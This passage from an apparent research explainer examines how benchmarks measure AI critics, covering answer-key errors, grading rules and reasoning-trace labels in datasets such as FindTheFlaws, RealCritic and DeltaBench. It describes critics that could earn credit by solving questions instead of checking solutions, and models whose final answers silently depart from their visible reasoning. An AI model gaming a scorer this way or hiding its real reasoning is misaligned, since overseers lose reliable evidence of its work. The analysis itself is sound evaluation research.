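Digital Applied reports that models' scores rose on the corrected set but their ranking stayed similar. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical exam questions, found much the same when the researchers removed 125 questions with suspect keys. All twelve models gained two or three percentage points, and only one pair, which had been tied, changed places. Bad keys lowered the scores of all strong models by about the same amount, so people who use a benchmark only to rank models may have little reason to notice them. A critic benchmark depends much more on each key, because a wrong one can turn a correct answer into a recorded error.

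### Can models check the keys?

In the medical study, Claude Opus 5.5 audited the official answers. It received each question with its answer options and official answer, but not the twelve models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before judging the official one. A second AI reviewer, instructed to defend the official answer, then examined every objection. An objection stood only if that reviewer also rejected the official answer.

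The AI auditor upheld the objection to the answer key on 59 of the 94 questions (63%) that all twelve models had missed and on which at least eight chose the same answer. It upheld the objection on 60 of the 445 questions (13%) where the four leading models merely disagreed. Agreement among models against the key is therefore a useful warning, but even the AI auditor upheld the key in over a third of such cases. The auditor may also share some of the twelve models' misconceptions, and the researchers did not have doctors check its conclusions.

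*Fantastic Bugs* (2025) used statistical patterns in models' answers to choose benchmark questions for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, the experts found problems in up to 84% of the chosen questions. Models can make the search for errors in answer keys much faster, but an expert still has to decide whether the model or the key is right.

### How two clinicians labelled Adversarial MedQA

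Adversarial MedQA, one of the FindTheFlaws datasets by Recchia and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to decide whether a recorded error is an error. It contains 319 medical exam questions, each with five possible answers. By the official key, GPT-4 had missed 255 of them (80%). The researchers chose this proportion so that the model would do no better than chance. They also made sure that the answers did not appear on the first page of a Google search.

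Two practising clinicians reviewed each question. One, called Clinician 1, covered the whole set, and nine others, mostly British general practitioners, took turns as Clinician 2. They could see GPT-4's long answer and look things up online, but could not see the answer key. Each had to choose an answer and explain what was wrong with GPT-4's reasoning. They reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

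On 97 questions (30%), neither clinician chose the official answer. Recchia and colleagues give three possible reasons: both clinicians got a hard question wrong, the official answer was wrong, or British and American medical practice differ. They could not tell which applied, so they marked the 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222.

A question counted as "reliable" if just one clinician agreed with the official answer, which is a weak check. If two people each chose at random from five options, at least one would pick the official answer 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²). Some of the 222 answer keys may therefore be wrong too.

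The clinicians may also have been too willing to believe GPT-4. On the first 149 questions, Clinician 1 agreed with the model 69.1% of the time and with the answer key 45.6% of the time, in a set where only a fifth of the model's answers were right according to the key. Either the key was wrong very often, or GPT-4's explanations persuaded the clinician to accept wrong answers.

For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model was known to do badly on this set and got only 20% right according to the key. Clinician 1's agreement with the model then fell to 57.6%, and agreement with the key rose to the same level. The people who served as Clinician 2 agreed with both the model and the key about 54% of the time before and after being told.

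Clinician 1 may have started reading more carefully and found more real errors. But simply becoming more reluctant to choose the model's answer would also have made Clinician 1 agree with the key more often, because the researchers had mostly selected questions on which the model's answer differed from the key. The change could also be due to chance or to differences between the two batches of questions, since the researchers had not designed the comparison as an experiment.

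Telling annotators how the items were selected can make them look for errors that aren't there, but not telling them may leave them too trusting. A better design might have annotators solve each question before they see the model's answer, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in the medical audit. That audit also included 60 random questions that every model had answered correctly, and the auditor wasn't told which they were. Controls like these would show how often an annotator objects to a correct answer.

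### The remedies and their costs

Adding a second expert can remove most of the false records, but it also removes some real errors. In the example with a model that is right 98% of the time, the 69 disagreements consist of 20 real mistakes and 49 correct answers. Suppose an expert judges each answer correctly 90% of the time. On average, one expert would record 18 of the real mistakes and 5 of the correct answers as errors, so about 21% of the records would be false. If an error were recorded only when two such experts agreed that the answer was wrong, and their mistakes were independent, the records would contain on average about 16 real mistakes and 0.5 correct answers, so about 3% would be false.

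In practice, experts with similar training probably make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. They also disagree a lot about details. Two doctors reviewed AI-written arguments about surgery for another FindTheFlaws dataset. Between them they objected to 1,077 sentences, but 479 of these (44%) were flagged by only one doctor.

Experts are also expensive and scarce. Labelling Hard2Verify took at least 2.5 hours per answer. Ansari and colleagues left 14 of CritPt's 70 questions unchecked, partly because they lacked specialists in the right subfields.

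Official solutions make the work faster, and annotators are less likely to accept a bad argument with a good one beside it. But the official solution can also be wrong, as in the question about the stars. Recchia and colleagues started with 187 expert-written solutions for a dataset of planted errors and kept 95. They dropped some because the model had failed to plant a reasonable error, but others because the original material contained mistakes or lacked the detail needed to check it.

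Tests that run a program are easy to repeat and don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, but they do depend on whoever wrote them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, are broken. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, five engineers reviewed each suspect task. Human reviewers found tests that checked too little in 9.4% of tasks, while AI agents found them in only 4.1%. Such tests let faulty code pass. Tests can also reject sound code, as the simulator did with six chip designs in *RTLReviewBench*.

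Even a perfect test shows only that a program fails, not why. For the 648 programs in FindTheFlaws, it was fairly easy to establish which were correct. Tests confirmed the planted bugs, and the annotators' verdicts led to a dispute in only 32 cases. But the annotators found problems with GPT-4's arguments for the correct verdicts on 323 of the programs. A benchmark that scores explanations therefore still needs people to write or check them.

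Formal proof gives the most certainty that an answer is right, provided the formal statement matches the original problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a set of 68 problems, 50 of which had existing formal statements. An AI wrote the other 18 statements, and Epoch AI says these passed its first review but may still contain errors. Formal proof is less useful for recording mistakes, because an argument that nobody has managed to formalize might be wrong or merely laborious to translate. A counterexample is often better because anyone who doubts the label can check it, as with the value k = 2 that refutes the olympiad claim about roots.

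Dropping every disputed question is the easiest remedy, but it is likely to remove the errors that matter most. In Adversarial MedQA, dropping them removes every question on which GPT-4's mistake fooled both clinicians, along with the questions whose answer keys are wrong. Suppose that a critic misses 20% of the errors that experts easily agree on and 60% of those they dispute, and that 30% of all real errors are disputed. The critic's true miss rate is 32%, but its miss rate on a benchmark without the disputed errors would be 20%.

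Repairing a faulty question rather than dropping it keeps more of the hard cases. For CMT-Benchmark, experts repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions, usually by correcting the official answer or stating a missing assumption, and dropped the other one. If only the official answer changes, a critic benchmark can keep the model's old answers and relabel them. If the question changes, the model has to answer it again, and experts have to label the new answers.

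Researchers can also publish disputed questions as a separate set, with each expert's judgement, and report critics' scores with and without them. Recchia and colleagues marked the 97 questions in Adversarial MedQA rather than deleting them, so other doctors, perhaps with American training, could still determine which of the recorded errors are real.

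## What should count as catching an error?

Even when the experts have recorded an error correctly, someone has to decide whether a critic found it. The easiest rule is to count any "flawed" verdict on a flawed answer as a catch. In Adversarial MedQA, 160 of the 222 reliable answers are flawed, so a critic that rejected everything would catch every error and be right 72% of the time. The clinician Recchia and colleagues used as a human baseline was right 57.7% of the time.

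Balanced F1 gives a score of zero to a critic that rejects everything, but it doesn't detect a critic that solves the question itself instead of checking the given solution. In the example about multiples of 4 and 6, such a critic could count four multiples in every block of 12 numbers (4, 6, 8 and 12 in the first block), which makes 32 up to 96, and then add 100 to get 33. It would then reject the generator's answer of 37 without finding the mistake in step 3.

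### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Recent models still do this often. For *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, two security experts read what four models wrote about 64 pairs of functions. One function in each pair had a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, and the other was the repaired version.

GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts were right 59% of the time, and its false-alarm rate was 38%. It must therefore have flagged about 56% of the buggy functions, but it named the right type of bug in only 13% of them. It flagged both versions in 33% of the pairs, so it also flagged the repaired version of more than half the buggy functions it caught. Some repaired functions may contain other bugs, but a critic that reacts to the recorded bug should usually change its verdict when that bug is gone.

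Naming the right type of bug isn't enough either. In one of the paper's examples, a model relies on an outdated comment and treats a function call as releasing some memory, so it reports the next use of that memory as the bug. The call only removes an entry from an index. The true bug comes a few lines later, where the program releases the memory and then reads from it to write a log message. A programmer who trusted the critique might repair the wrong line.

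Weaker models may do even less checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, reviewers called 30–75% of the correct rejections by one weak pairing "lucky", because the models had not done the work that would justify them.

### FindTheFlaws

Recchia and colleagues released FindTheFlaws in 2025 and published it at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. It scores verdicts and explanations separately on five datasets:

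| Dataset | What the critic judges | Errors | Reliable items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions | Natural | 222 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Solutions to graduate-level science questions | Planted by experts | 382 |
| Modified TheoremQA | Solutions to problems that apply theorems | Planted by a model | 190 |
| Python650 | Programs, and GPT-4's arguments about whether they work | Planted in the programs, semi-natural in the arguments | 1,266 arguments |
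| CELS | Arguments for both answers to questions on law, surgery and Lojban | Semi-natural | 372 arguments (4,022 sentences) |

Only the medical set in FindTheFlaws contains natural errors, so the benchmark is better evidence about the gap between critics' verdicts and their explanations than about how often critics miss errors that models make in ordinary use.

In the verdict task, the critic says whether a solution is correct or flawed. In the error-grading task, which uses only the flawed solutions, a grader model decides whether the critic described the same error as the expert. For the two sets of worked solutions, GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA, the critic has to identify the first error. For CELS, Recchia and colleagues score each sentence separately and keep only those that most annotators labelled the same way. Two doctors labelled the surgery sentences, so this presumably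 removes the 479 to which only one of them objected.

On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o's verdicts had an F1 of 0.691, close to the leading models' scores, but it identified the recorded error in only 41.0% of the flawed solutions.

The drop from 0.691 to 0.410 is a little misleading because the two numbers measure different things. The first is an F1 score that treats correct solutions as the positive class. Since half the solutions are correct, a critic that passed everything would score 0.667, almost as much as GPT-4o. The share of flawed solutions that GPT-4o flagged, 74.9%, is more informative. It means that GPT-4o identified the recorded error in at most 55% of the solutions it rightly rejected. The leading models flagged 92–96% of the flawed solutions, but their F1 scores were not much higher than GPT-4o's, which suggests that they also rejected more of the correct solutions.

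#### When experts describe different mistakes

In one version of the Python650 task, the critic has to explain what is wrong with an argument instead of giving a verdict. It reads a program and an argument that reaches the right conclusion about the program by faulty reasoning. The grader then compares the critic's explanation with one annotator's comments.

People also scored low on this measure. When the grader compared one annotator's comments with another's, it found a match in only 26.4% of cases.

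This doesn't necessarily mean the annotators disagreed. If an argument contained four equally obvious mistakes and each annotator mentioned one at random, their comments would match only 25% of the time, even though both annotators would be right. A critic that reports a real mistake can likewise lose marks because the annotator mentioned a different one, so we can learn little about a critic from a low score on this task.

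A benchmark can reduce the problem by recording every error that any annotator found and accepting a match with any of them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does something similar for mathematical proofs, comparing each error a critic reports with a list from expert referees. But its grader has to treat the list as complete, so a critic still gets no credit for a real error the referees missed. Someone would have to read the unmatched reports to find such errors.

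### When a model grades the explanations

FindTheFlaws needs a grader because people can describe the same error in many ways. Recchia and colleagues call their grader Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the model identifier they give belongs to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a critic, so it may have graded its own explanations.

The "expert baseline" for GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA also depends on a model. It measures how often OpenAI's o3, given the labelled correct and flawed solutions, agreed with the solutions' authors about where the first error was, so it doesn't show how well a human expert would do as a critic.

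Graders also need a rule for vague critiques. Suppose a critic responds to the answer about multiples of 4 and 6 by saying "the overlap in step 3 looks doubtful". A lenient grader might accept this because it points to the right place. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tells its grader, GPT-5.5, to reject any critique that doesn't name the same specific defect as the referees. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests how models criticize flawed inputs, gives two points for a precise diagnosis and one for a relevant explanation that misses the root cause. The same critiques could get very different scores under these two rules.

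Grading errors also make critics look more alike than they are. In *MMPCBench*, a panel of three models agreed with human annotators 78% of the time on 180 samples. If a grader were wrong 22% of the time, on correct and incorrect explanations alike, a critic that correctly explains 40% of errors would score 44% (0.40 × 0.78 + 0.60 × 0.22) and one that correctly explains 90% would score 72%, reducing the gap between them from 50 points to 28.

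Explanations are much easier to grade when there are experts' notes to compare them with. In the example with the outdated comment, a model that judged the explanation without such a note also treated the comment as accurate. A note about the real bug would have reduced its task to comparing two descriptions. The grading model can still make mistakes in that comparison, so people should grade a sample of the explanations themselves and report how often the model accepts bad ones and rejects good ones.

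### Judging a critique by its correction

*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the critic's corrected solutions instead of comparing explanations. The critic goes through a solution step by step, names the first error if it finds one, and then writes a corrected solution. The score is the share of corrected solutions that reach the right answer, which is easy to check against an answer key. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions, written by open models, to mathematics problems and multiple-choice science questions, and about half of them are wrong.

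Tang and colleagues had evidence that judging a critic by its verdicts alone wasn't enough. Graduate students read critiques by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct of solutions to 100 mathematics problems. The verdicts were right in 81.3% of cases, but almost a third of the right verdicts came with a critique that either missed the true error or complained about a step in a correct solution.

Scoring the correction catches some of these cases. A critic that rejected our example because it believed there were 17 multiples of 6 would repeat that mistake in its correction and get 25 + 17 − 4 = 38. But the critic that counted in blocks of 12 would answer 33 and get full marks.

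Tang and colleagues anticipated this shortcut. They told critics to keep the original steps up to the first error, and wrote instructions for a model to detect critics that solved the problem first or sidestepped the errors they had pointed out. Experts reviewed 100 critiques by hand and found that 98% followed the required format, so the researchers left the automatic check out of the scoring. However, a reasoning model can solve the problem in its chain of thought and then write a critique in the required order, and neither the automatic check nor the expert review would detect that.

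The scores suggest how much the shortcut could be worth. A critic that ignored the solution and answered the question itself would score its ordinary solve rate, shown in the first column:

| Model | Solves the question directly | Corrects another model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math-Instruct | 67.6% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 64.0% | 57.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 61.0% |
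| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 55.8% |

Four of the six models would have scored higher by ignoring the solution. A critic could also have scored about 50% by leaving every solution unchanged, and all six models scored lower than that on the GPQA questions. The models evidently weren't all using the shortcut, but the scoring would have rewarded them for it.

The only reasoning model in the table, o1-mini, directly solved just 20.1% of one set of college mathematics questions, while the other five models solved 40–46%. Something other than mathematical ability, perhaps the way it wrote its answers, may have lowered its solve rate. The result for o1-mini may therefore not be evidence that it made good use of the solutions.

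Correction scores can also underrate useful critiques. In the olympiad solution with the false claim about roots, a critic could refute the claim by trying k = 2 without knowing how to prove the result. That critique would be very useful to a supervisor, but a benchmark that required a correct proof would give it no credit.

The method also gives no extra credit for finding faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer. Tang and colleagues took their correct solutions from weaker models where possible, because those solutions more often contain flawed steps for a critic to find. But the score depends only on the final answer, so a critic that leaves the flawed steps uncorrected still gets full marks.

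A better test might remove any final answer from the critique and give it to a different model that usually can't solve the problem. Researchers could compare that model's corrections with those it makes when told only that the solution is wrong. Any improvement would have to come from the explanation. However, the second model might follow critiques even when they are wrong. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a reviewer rejected a correct answer of 17 to a geometry problem, and the solver changed it to 7.

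### Finding the first error

Localization avoids both problems, since a critic can point to a faulty step without repairing it and nobody has to interpret its explanation. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared localization with judging every step, using records of AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searching the web or handling a customer's request.

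Five models attempted 200 tasks, producing 1,000 records with 8,509 steps. Two annotators gave each step +1 if it helped, 0 if it made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. For example, following a valid link to a missing page scores 0. After an error, every step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

The best of the 20 critics, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking turned on, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in only 65.8% of the records. Fan and colleagues suggest that it is easier to notice errors in later steps than to find the mistake that caused them.

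The labelling rule gives critics credit even when they notice an error late. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of 10 and never recovers. A critic that approves the first five steps and rejects the last five labels seven of the ten correctly, but it names the wrong step as the first error. Late detection matters more for agents than for mathematics, because by step 6 the agent may have sent an email or deleted a file.

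Some of the gap arises because a critic must judge several steps correctly to locate one error. To find an error at step 4, it has to accept the first three steps and reject the fourth. If it judged each step correctly 81.6% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would succeed only 44% of the time. The true figure can be higher because real critics' mistakes aren't independent, and because finding an error doesn't require distinguishing helpful steps from neutral ones.

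The first-error score also credits a critic for reporting no errors in a record that has none. A critic that rarely reports errors can therefore score higher on this measure than on labelling single steps. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, was right about the first error in 37.5% of the records but labelled only 35.3% of the steps correctly. Separate scores for records with and without errors would show whether a critic can find errors or just rarely reports them.

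The best critic was not far from human performance at labeling steps. The original annotators had seen labels from three AI models, so Fan and colleagues had other people relabel 100 records without seeing the models' labels. The new annotators agreed with 84.06% of the original labels.

### How many alarms are right?

Whatever counts as a catch, the share of a critic's alarms that are right depends on how many of the answers are flawed. Let r be the share of answers that are flawed, F the share of those that the critic catches, and A its false-alarm rate. Then:

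share of alarms that are right = r × F / (r × F + (1 − r) × A)

A critic might catch 90% of flawed answers and wrongly flag 10% of correct ones. On a benchmark of 1,000 answers, half of them flawed, it would raise 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms would be right. In actual use, if only 50 of 1,000 answers were flawed, it would raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 32% would be right.

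| Share of answers that are flawed | Alarms that are right | Passed answers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |

The critic may still be worth using. When 5% of the answers are flawed, an answer it approves has only a 0.6% chance of being flawed. But the supervisor has to check 140 alarms to find 45 flawed answers. If the critic correctly explains 30 of those 45 flaws, only 21% of its alarms come with a correct explanation.

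This critic would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% for 90% of its alarms to be right when 5% of answers are flawed. Many benchmarks are too small to measure such a low rate. Hard2Verify, for instance, has only 42 fully correct answers. A critic that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of almost 7% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

To let readers make this correction for their own setting, a benchmark should report:

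- How many correct and flawed answers it contains, and how many of each the critic flagged. These counts give both rates and show how uncertain they are.
- How many flawed answers the critic flagged, how many it located correctly and how many it explained correctly, all as shares of the same total.
- How often the grader wrongly accepts or rejects an explanation, according to people who checked a sample.
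- How often the critic can solve the questions itself, and its miss rate on those it can't solve.

Readers also need to estimate what share of answers are flawed in their own setting, which they can do by having experts check a random sample. If the experts find 10 flawed answers among 200, the true share is probably between about 3% and 9%. At those rates, between 22% and 47% of the alarms raised by the critic above would be right.

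This calculation assumes that the critic's catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same in use as on the benchmark. If a better generator makes fewer errors but the remaining ones are harder to spot, the catch rate will fall too. If 5% of answers were flawed and the catch rate were 60% instead of 90%, only 24% of the alarms would be right, and the critic would miss 20 of the 50 flawed answers instead of 5.

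## Can a reasoning model's long chain of thought be marked like an answer?

Before a reasoning model writes its final answer, it produces a reasoning trace, in which it makes guesses, tests them and drops those that fail. A false step is normally a flaw in a finished solution, but it may do no harm in a trace because the model may correct it later.

Suppose a reasoning model works on the question about multiples of 4 and 6, whose answer is 33, and writes this trace:

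1. I need the numbers up to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6.
2. There are 25 multiples of 4.
3. There are 16 multiples of 6.
4. A number divisible by both is a multiple of 24.
5. There are 4 of those, so I have counted 4 numbers twice.
6. That gives 25 + 16 − 4 = 37.
7. Let me test this on a small number. 12 is divisible by both 4 and 6.
8. But 12 is not a multiple of 24.
9. So step 4 was wrong, and the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 12.
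10. Those are 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 84 and 96.
11. So I have counted 8 numbers twice.
12. That gives 25 + 16 − 8 = 31.
13. The answer is 31.

The model makes a false claim at step 4 and withdraws it at step 9. The wrong answer comes from the bad subtraction at step 12. What an expert should record depends on the marking rule:

| Marking rule | Steps recorded as wrong |
|---|---|
| First false step | 4 |
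| First uncorrected error | 12 |
| Every error and every step that depends on one | 4, 5, 6, 12, 13 |

### Choosing a marking rule

Recording the first false step takes the least work, because annotators can stop reading at step 4. But it directs a supervisor to a mistake the model has already fixed, and a critic that names step 12 gets no credit. To find the first uncorrected error, both the annotators and the critic have to read to the end, so this rule is unsuitable for testing a critic meant to interrupt a model while it is still working.

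Whether a trace counts as flawed can also depend on the rule. If the model had written 33 at step 12, the trace would contain a false step but no uncorrected error. A critic that passed it would have missed an error under one rule and been right under the other, so the same critic's miss and false-alarm rates on the same traces can be quite different under the two rules.

Hard2Verify marks any step that rests on an error as wrong. For traces, the rule must also specify when later steps stop counting as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a step is wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake ("error propagation") but right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach ("error cessation"). A step that starts a sound approach therefore counts as right even if the trace never states that the previous approach was bad.

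*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) sketches a different approach, treating reasoning as a graph that the model builds and revises. Each result is linked to the results it rests on, and after every step the expert judges whether the graph contains an error at that point. In our trace, it contains an error after steps 4 to 8 and from step 12 on, but not after steps 9 to 11. This record would suit a critic that reads along as the model works, because it shows when there is an error to object to.

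None of these rules covers tentative claims. If step 4 had begun with "maybe", some annotators would mark it false and others would treat it as a guess the model was about to test. A benchmark needs written instructions for such cases, or its labels will partly reflect the annotators' tastes.

Critics trained on ordinary solutions can wrongly reject solutions in which the generator corrected its own mistakes. Yang, He and colleagues tested three process reward models on solutions with correct final answers. The models accepted 98%, 93% and 79% of the solutions in which every step was right, but only 88%, 59% and 27% of those that contained corrected mistakes.

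Repairs also undermine a popular way of labelling steps automatically. Researchers have a model continue from a step several times, and count the step as correct if a continuation reaches the right answer. A model that continued from step 4 might well notice the problem with 12 and finish correctly, and the false claim would then be labelled correct. In a test by Yang, He and colleagues, labels based on two models' continuations agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement was lower for longer solutions.

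### DeltaBench

*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, the best-known benchmark of critics on reasoning traces. It contains 1,236 traces from three early reasoning models: QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Of these, 562 are on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 on general reasoning. Automatic checks selected traces that probably contained errors, so DeltaBench provides little evidence of how often a critic would report errors in a trace that has none.

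The average trace is about 4,400 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Marking every step would have been too much work, so the researchers split each trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. The average trace has 16 sections, and the longest has 53.

Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates then judged whether each section tried a new strategy, was useful, or contained an error. They also marked whether it contained a reflection, a passage in which the model reconsiders its work, and whether that reflection was correct. When they found an error, they recorded the first wrong step, an explanation and a correction. Three people annotated each trace and two more reviewed it, at a cost of about $15 per trace.

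One problem is to find the probability that lengths 1, x and y can form a triangle when x and y are random numbers between 0 and 3. At step 21 the model writes that x + y is always greater than 1, which is false for x = 0.2 and y = 0.3. The annotators marked the section containing this step as wrong. Their task was to judge whether a section contained any error, so a section with a false step presumably counts as wrong even if the model withdraws it later.

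#### Useless reflections and redundant sections

He and colleagues report that about 67.8% of the reflections in the traces were useless. However, their chart gives 67.8% as the share of traces without a single effective reflection. The two measures differ because a trace with nine useless reflections and one effective one would not count toward the chart's share. That share was lowest for DeepSeek-R1 (62.9%) and highest for Gemini (74.0%).

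The researchers define an effective reflection as one that leads to the right answer. Step 9 of our trace corrects a real mistake, but it doesn't count as effective because the model makes another mistake at step 12 and gets the answer wrong. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how often models notice their errors.

They also found that 27% of the reasoning was redundant on average, ranging from 20% for DeepSeek-R1 to 30% for QwQ. A section counted as useful if it helped the model towards the right answer. Redundant sections make a critic's job harder even if nothing in them is false, because the critic has to work out which parts of the trace the answer depends on.

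#### How critics and process reward models scored

For each trace, He and colleagues calculated an ordinary F1 with wrong sections as the positive class, then averaged over the traces. The table gives some of the results, with process reward models in the last three rows:

| Critic | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
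| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4% |
| o1-preview | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Even the best critic missed over 40% of the wrong sections, and most of the sections it flagged were ones that the annotators had marked as correct. The reasoning models did no better than the others. The researchers found that o1-preview often treated a trace as correct without checking it properly, and that small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output tended to answer the question instead of reviewing the trace.

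The process reward models' results depend heavily on the cut-off score below which a section counts as wrong. The table sets it at one standard deviation below the average score. With a cut-off based on the lowest 5% of scores, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rises to 46.5%, which would put it above GPT-4 Turbo, and the Skywork model rises to 23.5%. He and colleagues think this second cut-off makes the models look better than they are. No cut-off is needed to measure how often a model gives its lowest score to a section that really is wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B did so in 49% of the traces.

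Critics did worse on longer traces, while process reward models, which score one section after another, were steadier. Fan and colleagues saw a related pattern in their records of AI agents, where critics had trouble finding the first error. In the longest quarter of those records, Gemini got much worse without thinking turned on but stayed fairly stable with it.

DeepSeek-R1 scored an F1 of 0.33 on other models' traces and 0.21 on its own, a drop of 36%. As with Gemini on Hard2Verify, the mistakes in its own traces may simply have been harder to spot.

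### Newer critics on traces

The critics and generators in DeltaBench's original tests are now old. In 2026, Wang and colleagues, whose Hard2Verify results appeared earlier, also ran newer critics on 1,226 DeltaBench traces. Claude Opus 4.6 had a balanced F1 of 58.4%. Single copies of gpt-oss-120b scored between 53.3% and 55.7%, and the panel of three scored 61.5%, about the same as GPT-5.4.

The same critics did far better on the finished solutions in Hard2Verify, where Opus 4.6 scored 73.7% and the panel scored 82.3%. On DeltaBench's own measure, Opus 4.6 scored 43.4%, less than three points above GPT-4 Turbo's score in the original study, though the two models were given different prompts.

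The measured improvement in critics is surprisingly small, and the labels may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues' scoring ignores defects that a critic rates as "neutral" in severity, so a critic that sensibly gave a withdrawn mistake that rating could lose marks for it on DeltaBench. Relabelling a sample of the traces by first uncorrected error would show how much of the gap comes from the marking rule.

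Wang and colleagues also used a panel of four open models to review 1,920 traces by Nemotron 3 Super on problems from the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The traces averaged about 154 steps. The panel found at least one non-neutral defect in 372 of the 384 traces with wrong answers (97%) and in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (33%). Traces with right answers had an average of 0.17 defects that the panel labelled fatal.

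A "fatal" defect in a trace that reached the right answer may be a mistake the model repaired, a mistake that happened not to matter, or a false alarm. These traces have no expert labels, so nobody can tell how many of each there are. The number of defects per step also depends on how the software cuts a trace into steps. Wang and colleagues cut traces wherever a sentence ended before a blank line, because a model doing the cutting might alter the text.

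A critic might also guess whether a trace is flawed from its style. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found that correct traces tend to backtrack early, while wrong ones keep revising until late in the trace. On one set of competition problems, the first backtrack typically came about 2,000 words into correct traces and 3,000 words into wrong ones, by one of the paper's definitions. A critic that had learned this pattern could reach many right verdicts without finding any errors, so a benchmark of traces needs to make critics locate errors even more than a benchmark of solutions does.

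Another new benchmark, LensBench, uses planted errors because, as *ReasoningLens* (2026) explains, natural errors in long traces are very unevenly spread across types. GPT-5.4 removed traces that already contained errors, then inserted errors into the rest and rewrote the surrounding text to fit. This gives enough examples of each type, though the traces may still contain some unlabelled natural errors.

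### What happens when researchers inject an error into a trace

Planted errors can also show how a model treats mistakes in its own trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote the beginning of a solution containing an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. The researchers put this text at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They then checked the trace's conclusion and the final answer separately.

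The experiment used three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and the small model Qwen3-4B. On grade-school problems, the DeepSeek models ended their reasoning with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer in 55–78% of cases. In one example, the reasoning concludes that someone earns $20, but the final answer is the correct $18, with no mention of a mistake. The DeepSeek models openly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases. Qwen3-4B recovered openly in 42.7% of cases and silently in 20.1%.

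Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the errors internally. They considered whether the models had memorized the answers, but the effect persisted on new problems. It also persisted when they hid the question to stop the model from solving it again. This doesn't quite rule out that the model redid the sum, because a trace usually repeats the numbers in the question.

Silent recovery was much rarer when the mistakes were the models' own. The highest rate on unaltered traces was 1.9%, for the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on grade-school problems, but that counts all its traces, and most had nothing to recover from. Its reasoning ended in a wrong result in 17.5% of traces, and it recovered in about 11% of those, still far below 55%. The earlier multiplication experiments found a similar gap, perhaps again because planted slips tend to fall at easy steps.

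The experiment shows that a model's final answer doesn't always follow from its visible reasoning. It doesn't test models as outside critics, because nobody asked them to judge anything. A model succeeded if it gave the right final answer, even if it never reported, located or explained the error. A critic has to do at least one of these, usually for mistakes that another model treated as correct.

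Phan and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) when the models recovered from an injected error and when there was no error. They then added the average difference to the models' activity while the models looked for errors in ProcessBench. All four models caught about 5% more of the flawed solutions, though in a few settings they also rejected more correct ones. Silent recovery and criticism may therefore use some of the same internal processes, but the effect is too small for one to substitute for the other.

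### When the trace is hidden or misleading

Some developers keep their models' full traces private or show only a summary. Outside researchers can then test critics only on the summary, and its errors may differ from those in the trace. A summary of our trace might leave out steps 4 to 9, which would make it easier to mark. It might also turn a guess into a firm claim, or leave out the one step that was wrong. If another model wrote the summary, that model may have added its own mistakes.

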